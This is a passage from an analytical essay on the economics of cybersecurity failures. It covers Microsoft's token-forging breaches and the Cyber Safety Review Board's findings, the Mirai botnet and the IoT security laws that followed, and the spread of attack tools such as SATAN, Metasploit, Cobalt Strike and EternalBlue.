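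Once inside, the hackers sometimes forged tokens in the way Harris had feared. ProPublica reports that they used this method to take data from the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile and to read dozens of email accounts at the Treasury. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off seamless single sign-on, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. In 2022 it began offering the long-term alternative that Harris says the product manager promised in 2017.

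Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the hackers had exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product. In his written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Questions for the Record* (2021), Smith said Microsoft learned of the technique in November 2017, when the security firm CyberArk published it under the name Golden SAML. (SAML is the industry standard that the tokens follow.) He said the hackers had used it in only 15% of the attacks Microsoft had seen, and only after gaining an administrator's powers over the victim's network, when they had many other ways to proceed. For that reason, he said, Microsoft had concentrated on helping customers keep intruders out.

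Others agreed that the technique was not an ordinary product flaw. *Golden SAML* (Reiner, 2017), the CyberArk post that made the technique public, called it "not a vulnerability per se". CyberArk was promoting a product to defend against the technique, so it had no reason to play down the danger. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) also said that such techniques are not in themselves vulnerabilities in the design of sign-on systems. These systems have to trust the customer's server, and anyone who controls the server can abuse that trust.

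This is a good answer to the charge that Microsoft left a bug unpatched, but Harris had asked for a warning and a change of settings, and Microsoft could have provided both even if there was no bug to fix. The company told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it had not warned the government about the technique because it had not seen hackers use it. Wyden quoted a 2015 blog post in which a senior Microsoft employee wrote that anyone who obtained the signing certificate could easily impersonate a customer's server. So at least one person at Microsoft understood the general danger two years before CyberArk's post, even if nobody had worked out the whole attack.

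The 15% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the harm depends much more on who the victims were than on how many there were. Microsoft had identified about 60 cases by then, so the hackers had forged tokens in about nine of them.

Smith testified to Congress again on the day ProPublica published Harris's account. When a congressman asked whether Smith's earlier testimony about 2017 had been wrong, Smith said he had not read the article. ProPublica had sent Microsoft detailed questions nearly two weeks earlier.

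In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of defrauding investors through a scheme of concealment, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. People in the industry feared that the case would discourage security staff from recording problems honestly, since prosecutors could later use the records against them. In July 2024 a judge threw out most of the claims but allowed some about the company's public statements on security to proceed, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC dropped the remaining claims on 20 November 2025, before any court had ruled on whether they were true, and it cannot bring them again. Its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G.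 Brown* (2025), gives no reason beyond the agency's discretion.

### The stolen key of 2016

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and over 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Like the Russians, they used forged tokens, but this time the signing key belonged to Microsoft. Customers could not have prevented the theft by securing their own networks.

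The government asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts founded in 2022, to investigate. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes a series of errors that began years before the attack.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer email accounts, and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced keys for business accounts automatically but replaced consumer keys by hand. After a major cloud outage in 2021 was linked to this manual work, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys. It left the 2016 key in use and had no alarm for keys that were too old.

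Even so, the key should have opened only consumer accounts. Some customers had asked for a single place where programs could look up the keys for both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft provided one, but did not adequately update the software meant to tell the two kinds apart. As a result, its business email service, Exchange Online, accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The two errors together gave the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

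Microsoft also failed to notice the forged tokens until the State Department reported suspicious activity. When the Board published its report, the company still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The same group had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought the year before. Microsoft had given the engineer access without discovering that the laptop was compromised. It suspected that this intrusion was connected to the stolen key but had no direct evidence.

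In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the hackers had probably found the key in a file created when a system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that the file had ever contained the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but corrected the public statement only in March 2024, after the Board repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause could not properly judge their own risk.

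Customers' preferences may explain some of these decisions. An outage annoys customers immediately, but they cannot tell that a signing key is five years old. A supplier that responds to complaints will therefore tend to protect the service's reliability before its security. This is an inference, since the Board did not say why Microsoft made each choice.

### Microsoft and the other cloud providers

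The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and found that the company had given security investment and risk management too low a priority. It also warned that financial considerations must not undermine security, but it did not trace any of the errors to a sales target or a contract, and it did not examine Harris's claims. The official findings therefore establish that Microsoft neglected security, but the evidence that it did so to win business comes mainly from Harris and other former employees.

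Other cloud companies had better protection against this kind of attack. The table below summarises what they told the Board.

| Provider | How it protects logins |
|---|---|
| Google | Records most tokens in a database when it issues them, so that it can reject forgeries, and replaces keys automatically where possible |
| Amazon | Gives each user or role separate keys, and signs each request so that it authorises only one specific action |
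| Oracle | Gives each customer its own pair of keys for signing requests |
| Microsoft | Used one key to sign tokens for all consumer accounts and, because of the flaw, business accounts too |

Each protection that the Board recommended was already in use by at least one large provider, so technical difficulty is a weak excuse. Commercial pressure alone does not explain the failure, because Google and Amazon were competing in the same market. Google had rebuilt its defences after a group linked to the 2023 hackers broke into its systems in 2009. Microsoft was still using a consumer login system designed more than 20 years earlier.

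The comparison is somewhat uneven because the Board investigated Microsoft after a breach but relied on the other companies' descriptions of their own systems. None of the 12 members who took part worked for Google, Amazon or Oracle, but the deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike.

Government policy also played a part. The Board found that federal security rules for cloud services did not consistently require sound handling of keys and tokens. The US government was one of Microsoft's most important customers, and Harris's account suggests that the company was anxious to please it. Stricter rules might have given Microsoft a commercial reason to improve security.

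The Board quoted Gates's memo and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". The former employees' accounts to ProPublica support this. They said the product divisions had listened more to the response centre just after the memo, but that its influence then faded. The reform of 2002 may also have been too narrow for the cloud. The Security Development Lifecycle was mainly a method for writing safer programs, but a cloud company also has to run its systems safely every day, which includes replacing keys, watching for intruders and checking the computers of firms it buys. Several of the errors of 2021 to 2023 were in running systems.

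### Logs for customers who paid extra

The State Department detected the hackers because it had bought Microsoft's more expensive G5 licence, which included a log of every time someone opened a mailbox. The department's analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to raise an alarm when an unfamiliar program read the mail, and it did so in June 2023.

Few if any of the other victims had the log. When the Commerce Department asked for help, Microsoft switched the log on, but it recorded only later activity. Microsoft had not collected the earlier data because the department had not paid for the right licence. British investigators had the same problem when they tried to verify Microsoft's account of what the hackers had done.

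Selling the log separately was ordinary business practice. Storing so much data costs money, and Smith had told the Senate in 2021 that different customers had different needs. But it gave Microsoft an awkward incentive, because customers had to pay more to discover the consequences of its own mistakes. When a customer did not pay, part of the harm fell on others, an externality. If the State Department had bought the cheaper licence, the hackers might have kept reading all the victims' mail for much longer.

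Free logs alone would not have been enough. The Board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail, and that small ones would struggle to do so. The State Department, by contrast, had three years' experience looking for unusual access to mailboxes.

Microsoft had been warned about charging for logs by the SolarWinds campaign, after which it offered government customers its advanced logging free for only a year. After the 2023 breach, it promised to give customers their security logs at no extra charge and to keep them for up to six months. Federal agencies began receiving the logs in February 2024, according to Federal News Network. Asked why this had taken so long, Smith said the company had focused on the cost of keeping the logs. He added, "I wish we had moved faster and had gone farther."

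### The Secure Future Initiative and its results

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023. In January 2024 it disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into senior employees' email, and it later learned that the hackers had also reached some of its source code. The Board's report, published in April 2024, recommended that Microsoft consider delaying new features until it had made substantial security improvements, which was close to what Gates had ordered in 2002. Nadella told employees to "do security" if they had to choose between it and another priority.

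At the hearing in June 2024, Smith accepted every finding in the report and said that the equivalent of about 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the response, as MeriTalk reported. That is four times the number that reviewed Microsoft's code in 2002, though the company was also much larger by 2024. According to Government Technology, Smith explained the failures by saying that Microsoft had hired so many security experts that other employees came to rely on them. This explanation does not involve profit, but it is compatible with Harris's account, because people who are rewarded for new features have good reason to leave security to someone else.

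Microsoft also changed those rewards. In May 2024 it announced that senior executives' pay would depend partly on progress towards its security goals. Smith (2024), in *Microsoft’s Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, later told the committee that security would become part of performance reviews throughout the company. Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and received about $5m, roughly half what he would otherwise have got. His total pay still rose by more than 60%, to about $79m, mainly because of share awards, so for him at least the share price remained a much stronger incentive than the security targets.

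Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, reported in *Cyber Safety Review Board* "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its basic security. In September 2024 the company announced that its login systems now kept signing keys in dedicated secure hardware and replaced them automatically, which addressed two of the errors behind the 2023 breach.

In January 2025, before the Board could check Microsoft's progress, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board's. At the time, the Board was investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

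In July 2025 hackers, some of them linked to China, attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, on servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft had issued patches earlier that month, but they did not fully fix the vulnerabilities, so it had to release emergency replacements. The security firm Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised systems. That month Microsoft also stopped using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, after journalists reported that the Americans supervising them often lacked the skill to check their work.

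Also that July, the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Microsoft's cloud login system that could have let him take control of almost any customer's accounts. An old part of the system did not properly check which customer a token came from. As in the 2023 breach, Microsoft's software accepted tokens that it should have rejected. But this time Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of Mollema's report and said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

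## Cheap connected devices and the Mirai botnet

Microsoft could repair Mollema's flaw for every customer at once because it ran the login system, but a company that makes a $30 security camera may have no further contact with it after the sale. In the 2010s manufacturers put small computers into cameras, video recorders, routers and televisions, and these devices became known as the internet of things. Many had the same password as every other unit of their model and no practical way to receive patches. When an attacker took one over to attack somebody else, the maker had already made its sale and the owner seldom noticed. In 2016 three young Americans built a botnet called Mirai from such devices.

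### Shared passwords and inherited software

According to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025), some manufacturers give each unit a random password, while others use the same one for every unit, such as "admin" for both username and password. A shared password is cheaper because the factory can install the same software on every unit and print a single manual.

Leaving out security saves little per camera, but the profit on a cheap camera is also small. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm makes $2 on a $30 camera, and that a unique password and a few years of patches would cost $1 per camera. Adding them would either halve the firm's profit or raise the price to $31, a dollar more than a rival's camera that looks the same. The firm bears almost none of the harm when its cameras are used to attack strangers, so even a $1 cost is enough to deter it from adding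 these protections.

The company that sells a connected device under its brand often did not write most of the software on it. Chip makers supply a software development kit, which is a bundle of drivers and programs, and other firms add their own programs and brand. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a 2026 report by a company that scans the internet for connected devices, found that often nobody in this chain clearly takes responsibility for the kit. For example, the developers of Boa, a small web server program, abandoned it in 2005. In July 2026 Censys still found it on more than 500,000 machines, including over 82,000 cameras. About 19,900 of the machines also had a certificate from Realtek, a chip maker whose kits have included Boa. The brands that sell these devices may not know that Boa is on them, and owners generally can't remove it because the devices accept only a complete set of software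 signed by the manufacturer.

One of the passwords that Mirai tried, "xc3511", came from video recorders built around parts from Xiongmai, a Chinese supplier that few buyers had heard of. Owners could change the password on the recorder's web page, but a second password, which allowed remote commands, stayed the same.

Owners also had little reason to suspect a problem. *Testing And Hardening IoT Devices Against the Mirai Botnet* (2020) cites an experiment in which Mirai had a negligible effect on the power that several devices used in normal operation. The devices sent much more data during an attack, but a household with an unlimited connection would not pay extra for it.

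Censys puts much of the blame on users' security habits. It found 117,000 routers of one common type whose login pages were open to the internet, and took this as a sign that many owners had never changed the factory settings. But it also notes that manufacturers market routers as "plug and play" and that most people have no training in configuring them. It seems unfair to call these owners careless unless somebody told them to change the password and the device let them.

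### How researchers measured Mirai

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) reconstructs the botnet's history from seven months of data. The team included researchers from universities, Google and two companies that protect websites from attack.

An infected device contacted internet addresses at random, looking for machines that accepted Telnet, an old system for typing commands into a distant computer. When it found one, it tried 10 username and password pairs from a list of 62. If a pair worked, the device reported it to a server, and another program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device shut out competing attackers and began its own search. Restarting a device removed Mirai but didn't change the password that had let it in.

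To count the infected devices, the researchers used a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million addresses monitored for unexpected traffic. Mirai's messages were easy to recognise because of a shortcut in its code. Each message contained a 32-bit number that is normally random, but Mirai used the address it was contacting. This would happen by chance only once in 2³² messages. The telescope received about 370 billion messages, so chance alone would produce about

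370 billion ÷ 2³² ≈ 86

matches. The researchers found 116.2 billion.

The matching messages came from 55.4 million addresses, but there were far fewer devices, because internet providers often give the same device a new address. The researchers therefore counted the machines that were searching at the start of each hour. The slowest searches they included sent about five messages a second. At that rate, a device's messages would reach the telescope about once every three minutes, so an active device was unlikely to go undetected for long.

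Mirai emerged on 1 August 2016. It infected about 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The botnet held 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, and had shrunk to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

Identifying the devices was harder. The team searched Censys's scans for identifying messages from the infected addresses, but could identify less than a third of the replies. Most of the devices they could identify were security cameras, video recorders and home routers, but the proportions depended on how a device replied. Cameras and recorders accounted for 37% of replies from encrypted web pages, and routers for 6%. Among replies from file-transfer programs, routers accounted for half and cameras for hardly any. The study therefore shows the main types of device but not a reliable share for each.

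Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices in September, and ten networks had 44%. The number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia, the worst-affected network, had fallen by 98.5% by the following February. Antonakakis and colleagues suspected that some operators had taken action. If so, their action would support Varian's view that network operators are better placed than users to stop such attacks.

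The peak in November came from a variant that exploited a flaw in the remote management of home routers. It cut off about 900,000 customers of Deutsche Telekom, a German internet provider. The company soon sent its routers a patch that required little work from customers. Deutsche Telekom had customers who paid monthly and noticed the harm, and it could update their routers remotely. Most camera makers had neither such customers nor remote updates, so this case cannot show which mattered more.

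Makers had little technical excuse for shared passwords, because giving each device its own password requires no new technology. Missing updates are more excusable, because a safe update system needs cryptography that works on a weak processor and a way to restore the old software if the new version fails. The study still attributed Mirai's rise mainly to makers' neglect of precautions that were already normal on desktop computers.

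### The attacks on Krebs and Dyn

On 21 September 2016 Mirai attacked KrebsOnSecurity, the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who had been reporting on people who sold such attacks. The attack reached 623 gigabits a second, 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. If 200,000 devices had taken part, each would have needed to send only about 3 megabits a second, less than many video streams use. The site went offline the next day and stayed down for nearly four days, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017). Akamai, which had been protecting the site for free, stopped because the effort was affecting its paying customers, and Google took over the protection.

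Akamai gave the researchers a sample of 12,847 addresses that had taken part in the attack. Of these, 96.4% matched devices that the telescope had recorded searching for others to infect, which is strong evidence that Mirai was responsible.

A month later, on 21 October, attackers flooded Dyn, a company that translated website names into numerical addresses, with traffic. Many people in Europe and North America could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter, although those companies' own machines were working. About 71% of the addresses used in the attack matched those of Mirai-infected devices, so other machines may also have been involved.

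Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that the attacker was probably targeting gaming companies and disrupted Dyn's other customers by accident. The Dyn addresses under attack were linked to Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet was attacking Xbox Live and other gaming services.

### The protection business behind Mirai

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman created Mirai. Jha and White, who were 21 and 20 when they pleaded guilty in 2017, had founded ProTraf Solutions, which sold owners of servers for the video game Minecraft protection against floods of traffic. A large Minecraft server could earn substantial revenue, but attacks slowed the game down for its players.

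To find new customers, Jha and White attacked websites and then either demanded money to stop or offered their protection service, according to Security Boulevard (2018). PC Gamer's *Internet security expert links massive botnet DDoS attacks to Minecraft disputes* reports that an executive at ProxyPipe, a rival protection firm, told Krebs that ProTraf was behind attacks on his company in 2015, before Mirai existed. An FBI agent quoted in Techdirt's *How Minecraft Led To The Mirai Botnet* said Mirai was originally meant to help its creators "corner the Minecraft market". They later rented the botnet to other criminals and used it for click fraud, in which infected devices pretend to be people clicking on advertisements. Commercial motives therefore influenced both the makers who left the devices open and the attackers who used them.

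At the end of September 2016, about a week after the attack on Krebs, Jha published Mirai's source code on a hackers' forum under the name Anna-senpai. The usual explanation is that he wanted to hide its origin, since having a copy would no longer identify him as the author. According to IT Pro's *Mirai*, the FBI did not believe the three creators carried out the later attack on Dyn. In 2018 a court sentenced them to probation and community service after they helped the FBI with other cases.

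Other criminals quickly adapted the code. By the end of February 2017 the researchers had found 33 separate groups of control servers and 1,028 versions of the program, which together used 371 different passwords. They counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims, including game companies, a Liberian phone company and a Russian cooking blog. Some operators attacked one another, and 47 of the 484 control servers were targets.

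### What the new laws require

The US Congress passed a law in 2020 that set security standards for connected devices the federal government buys. There is also a voluntary federal labelling scheme. California, the United Kingdom and the European Union went further and regulated devices sold to the public.

| | California's device law | UK product security law | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
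| Start date | 1 January 2020 | 29 April 2024 | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties |
| Passwords | A unique password, or one the owner must set, counts as reasonable security for logins from outside the home network | Unique to each unit or chosen by the user, and not easy to guess | Secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access |
| Security updates | No specific duty | Maker must publish how long updates will last, but may choose the period | Free updates, normally for at least five years |
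| Reported flaws | No specific duty | Maker must publish a contact and respond to reports | Maker must handle reports, fix flaws and tell the authorities about those under attack |
| Maximum fine | None specified | £10m or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | €15m or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's law requires "reasonable" security features suited to the device and the information it handles. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, so buyers and botnet victims cannot sue under it. The security researcher Robert Graham objected in 2018 that the law encouraged makers to add security features, when the greater need was to remove insecure ones.

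The UK law makes importers and distributors responsible as well as manufacturers, and requires a statement of compliance with each product. A published support period also helps with the lemons problem, because shoppers can compare how long two cameras will get updates. Without such a rule, few makers publish one. In 2024, US Federal Trade Commission staff looked at 184 connected products and could not find the support period on the manufacturer's web page for nearly 89% of them.

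Voluntary promises had been slow to work in Britain. The government published a code of practice in 2018, but surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that the share of makers with a public policy for receiving reports of flaws rose only from about one in ten that year to about one in four in 2022. This slow progress explains why the government acted, but the figures predate the law and so do not measure compliance with it. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, can order recalls as well as issue fines. No maker is known to have paid anything close to the maximum fine.

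The EU law covers almost all products with software in them, not only consumer devices. A maker may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must list the product's main software components and check any that come from others. This addresses the Boa case, because the company whose brand is on the product becomes responsible for the chip maker's kit too. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to give the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

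Manufacturers objected to the cost. The European Commission estimated that compliance would cost up to €29bn in a market with a turnover of €1,485bn, or about 2%, and that the law would save companies €180bn to €290bn a year in losses from security incidents. The Commission was defending its own proposal, and the savings are much harder to predict than the costs. In 2023 Siemens, Ericsson and other large companies warned that a shortage of approved inspectors could delay supplies. Most products will not need an outside inspection, which weakens this objection but means that buyers must rely on the manufacturer's own claim that a product complies.

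Open-source developers, who publish code that anyone can use and change, feared that the law would make them liable for products that other people sold. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation and other open-source organisations warned that the law could discourage people from publishing code. Lawmakers responded by exempting free software supplied outside commercial activity and giving lighter duties to foundations that support it. A company that puts free code in a commercial product is still responsible for that code.

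Security experts also criticised the 24-hour rule because a government could use reports of unpatched flaws for spying, as in Anderson's example of the Windows flaw.

### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Aisuru, a botnet derived from Mirai, appeared in 2024 and infected routers, video recorders and other devices. In November 2025, Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf produced a flood of 31.4 terabits a second, according to The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026). The attack was about 50 times the size of the one on Krebs, but it lasted only 35 seconds, and Cloudflare, which protects websites, blocked it automatically. Large protection companies have improved since 2016, but their customers still have to pay for protection from attacks sent through other people's televisions and cameras.

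Kimwolf infected more than two million Android devices, mostly off-brand televisions. Many were behind home routers, which normally block connections from outside. The attackers got past the routers through residential proxy networks, which send customers' internet traffic through other people's home devices. One such network, IPIDEA, had hidden its software in at least 600 Android apps. Once inside a home network, the attackers looked for devices with an open debugging connection meant for developers.

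In March 2026 the US Justice Department and foreign partners seized servers and domain names used by Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets (Help Net Security, *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks*, 2026). Only 9% of Aisuru's reported control servers stayed active, but four months later the number of known servers was more than double its level before the seizure. Censys warns that this count relies on public reports that may include false alarms. In July the network operator Arelion still attributed about a third of the attack traffic on its network to Aisuru (Tarre, *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic*, 2026).

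Kimwolf broke up into more than 20 competing botnets. Nokia, which helped with the operation, reported that the number of devices used in attacks each day rose from about one million to between eight and nine million. The record-breaking attacks became less frequent, though. *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that by September law enforcement was having some effect, but individual attacks were growing more intense.

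It is too early to judge the EU law by these botnets, since its main requirements have not taken effect. The older laws probably made shared passwords rarer on well-known brands in the places they cover, but some makers were dropping them anyway. Hikvision, a large Chinese camera maker, started requiring owners to set a password in 2015, before Mirai. Old devices also stay in use for years, and many infected devices are in countries without such laws.

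Kimwolf also exploited a gap in the password rules. An open debugging connection may not require a password at all, so a ban on shared passwords does not remove it. California's general duty of reasonable security might cover such a connection, and the EU's requirement for secure default settings should. But these rules are hard to enforce against a little-known seller who ships televisions directly from abroad.

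Britain could eventually provide a useful test, if researchers compare infections among devices sold there before and after April 2024 with infections in similar countries. The available figures are not detailed enough for that comparison. According to TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks*, the security company Qrator Labs reported in 2026 that the largest botnet it tracked had grown from 1.33 million to 13.5 million devices in about a year, and that the UK had become one of its five largest sources. The published figures do not include the types of device or when people bought them, so they cannot show whether the law should have kept the infected British devices off the market.

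## How attack tools reached unskilled and criminal users

Breaking into computers once took expert knowledge, but people without it can now do so with a program someone else wrote. After Paras Jha published Mirai's source code, for example, criminals used it to run botnets of their own. Security experts have argued since the 1990s about who should have such programs. The programs spread through commerce, but also because hobbyists gave some away and governments lost control of others.

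### The dispute over SATAN

On 5 April 1995, according to the University of Fribourg, the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released a free program called SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks) on the internet. SATAN examined computers remotely and listed their known security holes. According to the announcement *What SATAN Is* (1995), it did not break in, and it came with a tutorial on each problem and how to fix it.

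Companies mostly sold scanners like SATAN to corporate and government administrators, but SATAN was free and as easy to use as a web browser. Mike Higgins, who ran the US Defense Department's computer security team, compared its release to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995). He and others asked Farmer to give the program only to people who would use it responsibly. Farmer refused, and The Independent reported that his employer, the computer maker Silicon Graphics, fired him over his plan to release it.

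Farmer blamed the administrators of the internet's computers for failing, through ignorance or laziness, to fix dozens of known holes that had known remedies. He predicted that "a great number of systems will get hammered". He regretted this, but thought that only fear would make administrators act. Eugene Spafford, who had supervised him at university, was unsure whether Farmer and Venema wanted to help people or to become notorious.

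The flaws SATAN looked for were all public and already known to experts, though few people knew where to find the information. Determined intruders also had the program before its release. Investigators had watched the hacker Kevin Mitnick steal an early copy that February, and a post in *Summary* (1995) claimed that old versions were circulating underground. Restricting the release would have kept SATAN from beginners and many administrators, but not from intruders like Mitnick.

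Beginners were interested in SATAN. Venema told the Dutch magazine Computable that half the people who visited its web page asked whether it ran on a PC or a Mac, which he took as a sign of a true layman. SATAN needed Unix, so most of those who asked could not have used it.

The disaster did not come, and by 10 April subscribers to a security mailing list were joking that the internet had survived. But nobody counted break-ins before and after the release, so this is weak evidence that SATAN did no harm. The evidence against Farmer's own prediction is stronger. In late 1996 he surveyed about 1,700 websites of banks, newspapers and other prominent organisations, and judged that intruders could break into or disable more than 60% of them. Either SATAN had not frightened the owners enough to secure their sites, or their fear had faded by then.

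### Metasploit and the tools of paid testers

Metasploit went further than SATAN because it contained working exploits. In *Metasploit and Money*, H. D. Moore (2010) recalls that he started it in 2003 while working for a small firm that did penetration tests, in which a customer pays specialists to break into its systems and report how they did it. (He is not the Moore who measured Code Red.) The exploits published online were often badly documented and worked only on systems much like their author's. Moore's employer had no time for the problem, so he worked on it for fun.

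Metasploit separated the exploit, which gets into a computer, from the payload, the program that runs once the exploit has worked. Version 2.0, released in April 2004, came with 19 exploits and 27 payloads, so users did not have to write their own. Some people called it a "crappy script kiddie tool", meaning one for people who run attack programs without understanding them. Moore thought this was unfair because his team had rewritten every exploit from scratch. But the rewriting also let unskilled users rely on code that had previously needed an expert to make it work.

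Volunteers improved Metasploit quickly until early 2008, when two of its three leading developers left to concentrate on their paid jobs. The third, Moore, recruited replacements, and in October 2009 he sold the project to Rapid7, a company whose main product searched networks for vulnerabilities. Dark Reading's *Metasploit Project Sold To Rapid7* (2009) reported that Rapid7 gave the project a team of five. Moore wrote that the team did more in three months than the project would otherwise have done in a year.

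Rapid7 (2010) counted 247 new exploit modules in the nine months after it bought Metasploit. It also said that more than 740,000 people had downloaded or updated the software in the first half of 2010, up 91% on the previous six months. The basic version stayed free, but the company added paid ones, including Metasploit Pro (*Metasploit anniversary marks world's most successful open source acquisition*, 2010). According to Rapid7 (2014), the number of people contributing code rose from 17 in 2009 to about 150 in 2014. None of these figures shows how many users were criminals. Researchers at what is now Cisco's security team, Talos, expected the sale to affect the threats everyone faced, because full-time developers would write a lot of new code.

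Rapid7 had a legitimate market for exploits. Customers who cannot judge whether a product is secure can at least pay someone to attack it, and managers find a successful break-in hard to ignore. But the features that make a tool useful for these tests also make it useful to criminals.

Cobalt Strike, first sold in 2012, is the best-known example. It lets testers control the computers they have broken into. *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2021) called it the most commonly used program of its kind and said that both attackers and hired testers had used it in numerous operations. Cobalt Strike can disguise its traffic as visits to ordinary websites, and *Striking Back At Cobalt* (2025) tested a way to detect it when it imitated four different sites. Testers use the disguise to find out whether a customer would notice a skilled intruder,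 while criminals use it to stay hidden.

The seller vetted its customers, so criminals mostly used pirated copies. These earned the company nothing and damaged its reputation, which gave Fortra, the current owner, a commercial reason to act against them. In 2023, Fortra and Microsoft obtained a US court order against servers that ran pirated copies. In 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen online had fallen by 80% in two years.

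### EternalBlue and the owners who had not patched

The NSA never meant anyone else to have EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. The NSA faced the choice that Ross Anderson had described, and kept the flaw for spying until it learned that someone had stolen the exploit. It then told Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

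On 12 May the WannaCry worm used the stolen exploit to infect more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money to restore them. A researcher stopped it that evening by activating a "kill switch" in its code. NotPetya, which used the same exploit, followed on 27 June. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. If they were right, two governments carried out these attacks with an exploit stolen from a third, and no company selling attack tools was involved.

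The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) examined why England's National Health Service (NHS) was so exposed to WannaCry. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. Officials estimated that the NHS cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

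NHS Digital, the service's computing agency, had told trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install the patch. It had no power to make them do so, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the trusts could have patched them. They could also have kept the worm out by managing their firewalls properly.

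Some owners had no patch to install. About 5% of NHS computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing free patches in 2014. Some MRI scanners had XP built in, and only their manufacturers could update them. NHS officials told the auditors that the manufacturers' support was often poor. A hospital could disconnect such a scanner from its network, but staff might then have to transfer the results by hand. Microsoft still made XP patches for large customers who paid for extended support, and it released one to everybody immediately after the attack, so technical difficulty had not stopped it from doing so earlier.

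Commercial pressure is a poor explanation for the trusts' own delay, because they were public bodies and suffered much of the harm themselves. The auditors found no clear relationship between whether a trust was infected and its official leadership rating. But 23 of the 34 infected trusts had more staff than the median, and some trusts said they had difficulty merging their computer systems and running many versions of Windows.

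NotPetya showed how one owner's delay in patching could hurt others. It first spread through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program widely used in Ukraine, and then through company networks. It used EternalBlue but also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to enter patched ones. It demanded a ransom but gave victims no working way to recover their files. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10bn.

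Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling exploits and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. He had an interest in drawing attention away from the flaw in Microsoft's own software, but his criticism was fair. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, computer owners would have had years to install the patch, and many would have replaced their machines in the meantime.

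### Whether publication leads to more attacks

The Shadow Brokers wanted to do damage, but security researchers also publish vulnerabilities and exploits, often for Farmer's reason. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises several attempts to measure what happens after publication. Bilge and Dumitras studied data from 11 million computers and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000, partly because the earlier attacks had targeted so few machines.

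Attackers often don't wait for publication. Charrier and Weiner studied 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 and found that attackers had used 97 of them (70%) before defenders had any chance to respond. Researchers also don't publish exploits for most flaws. Householder and colleagues found public exploit code for only 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities, about 4%. Half of those exploits appeared within two days, but a few came so late that the average was 91 days.

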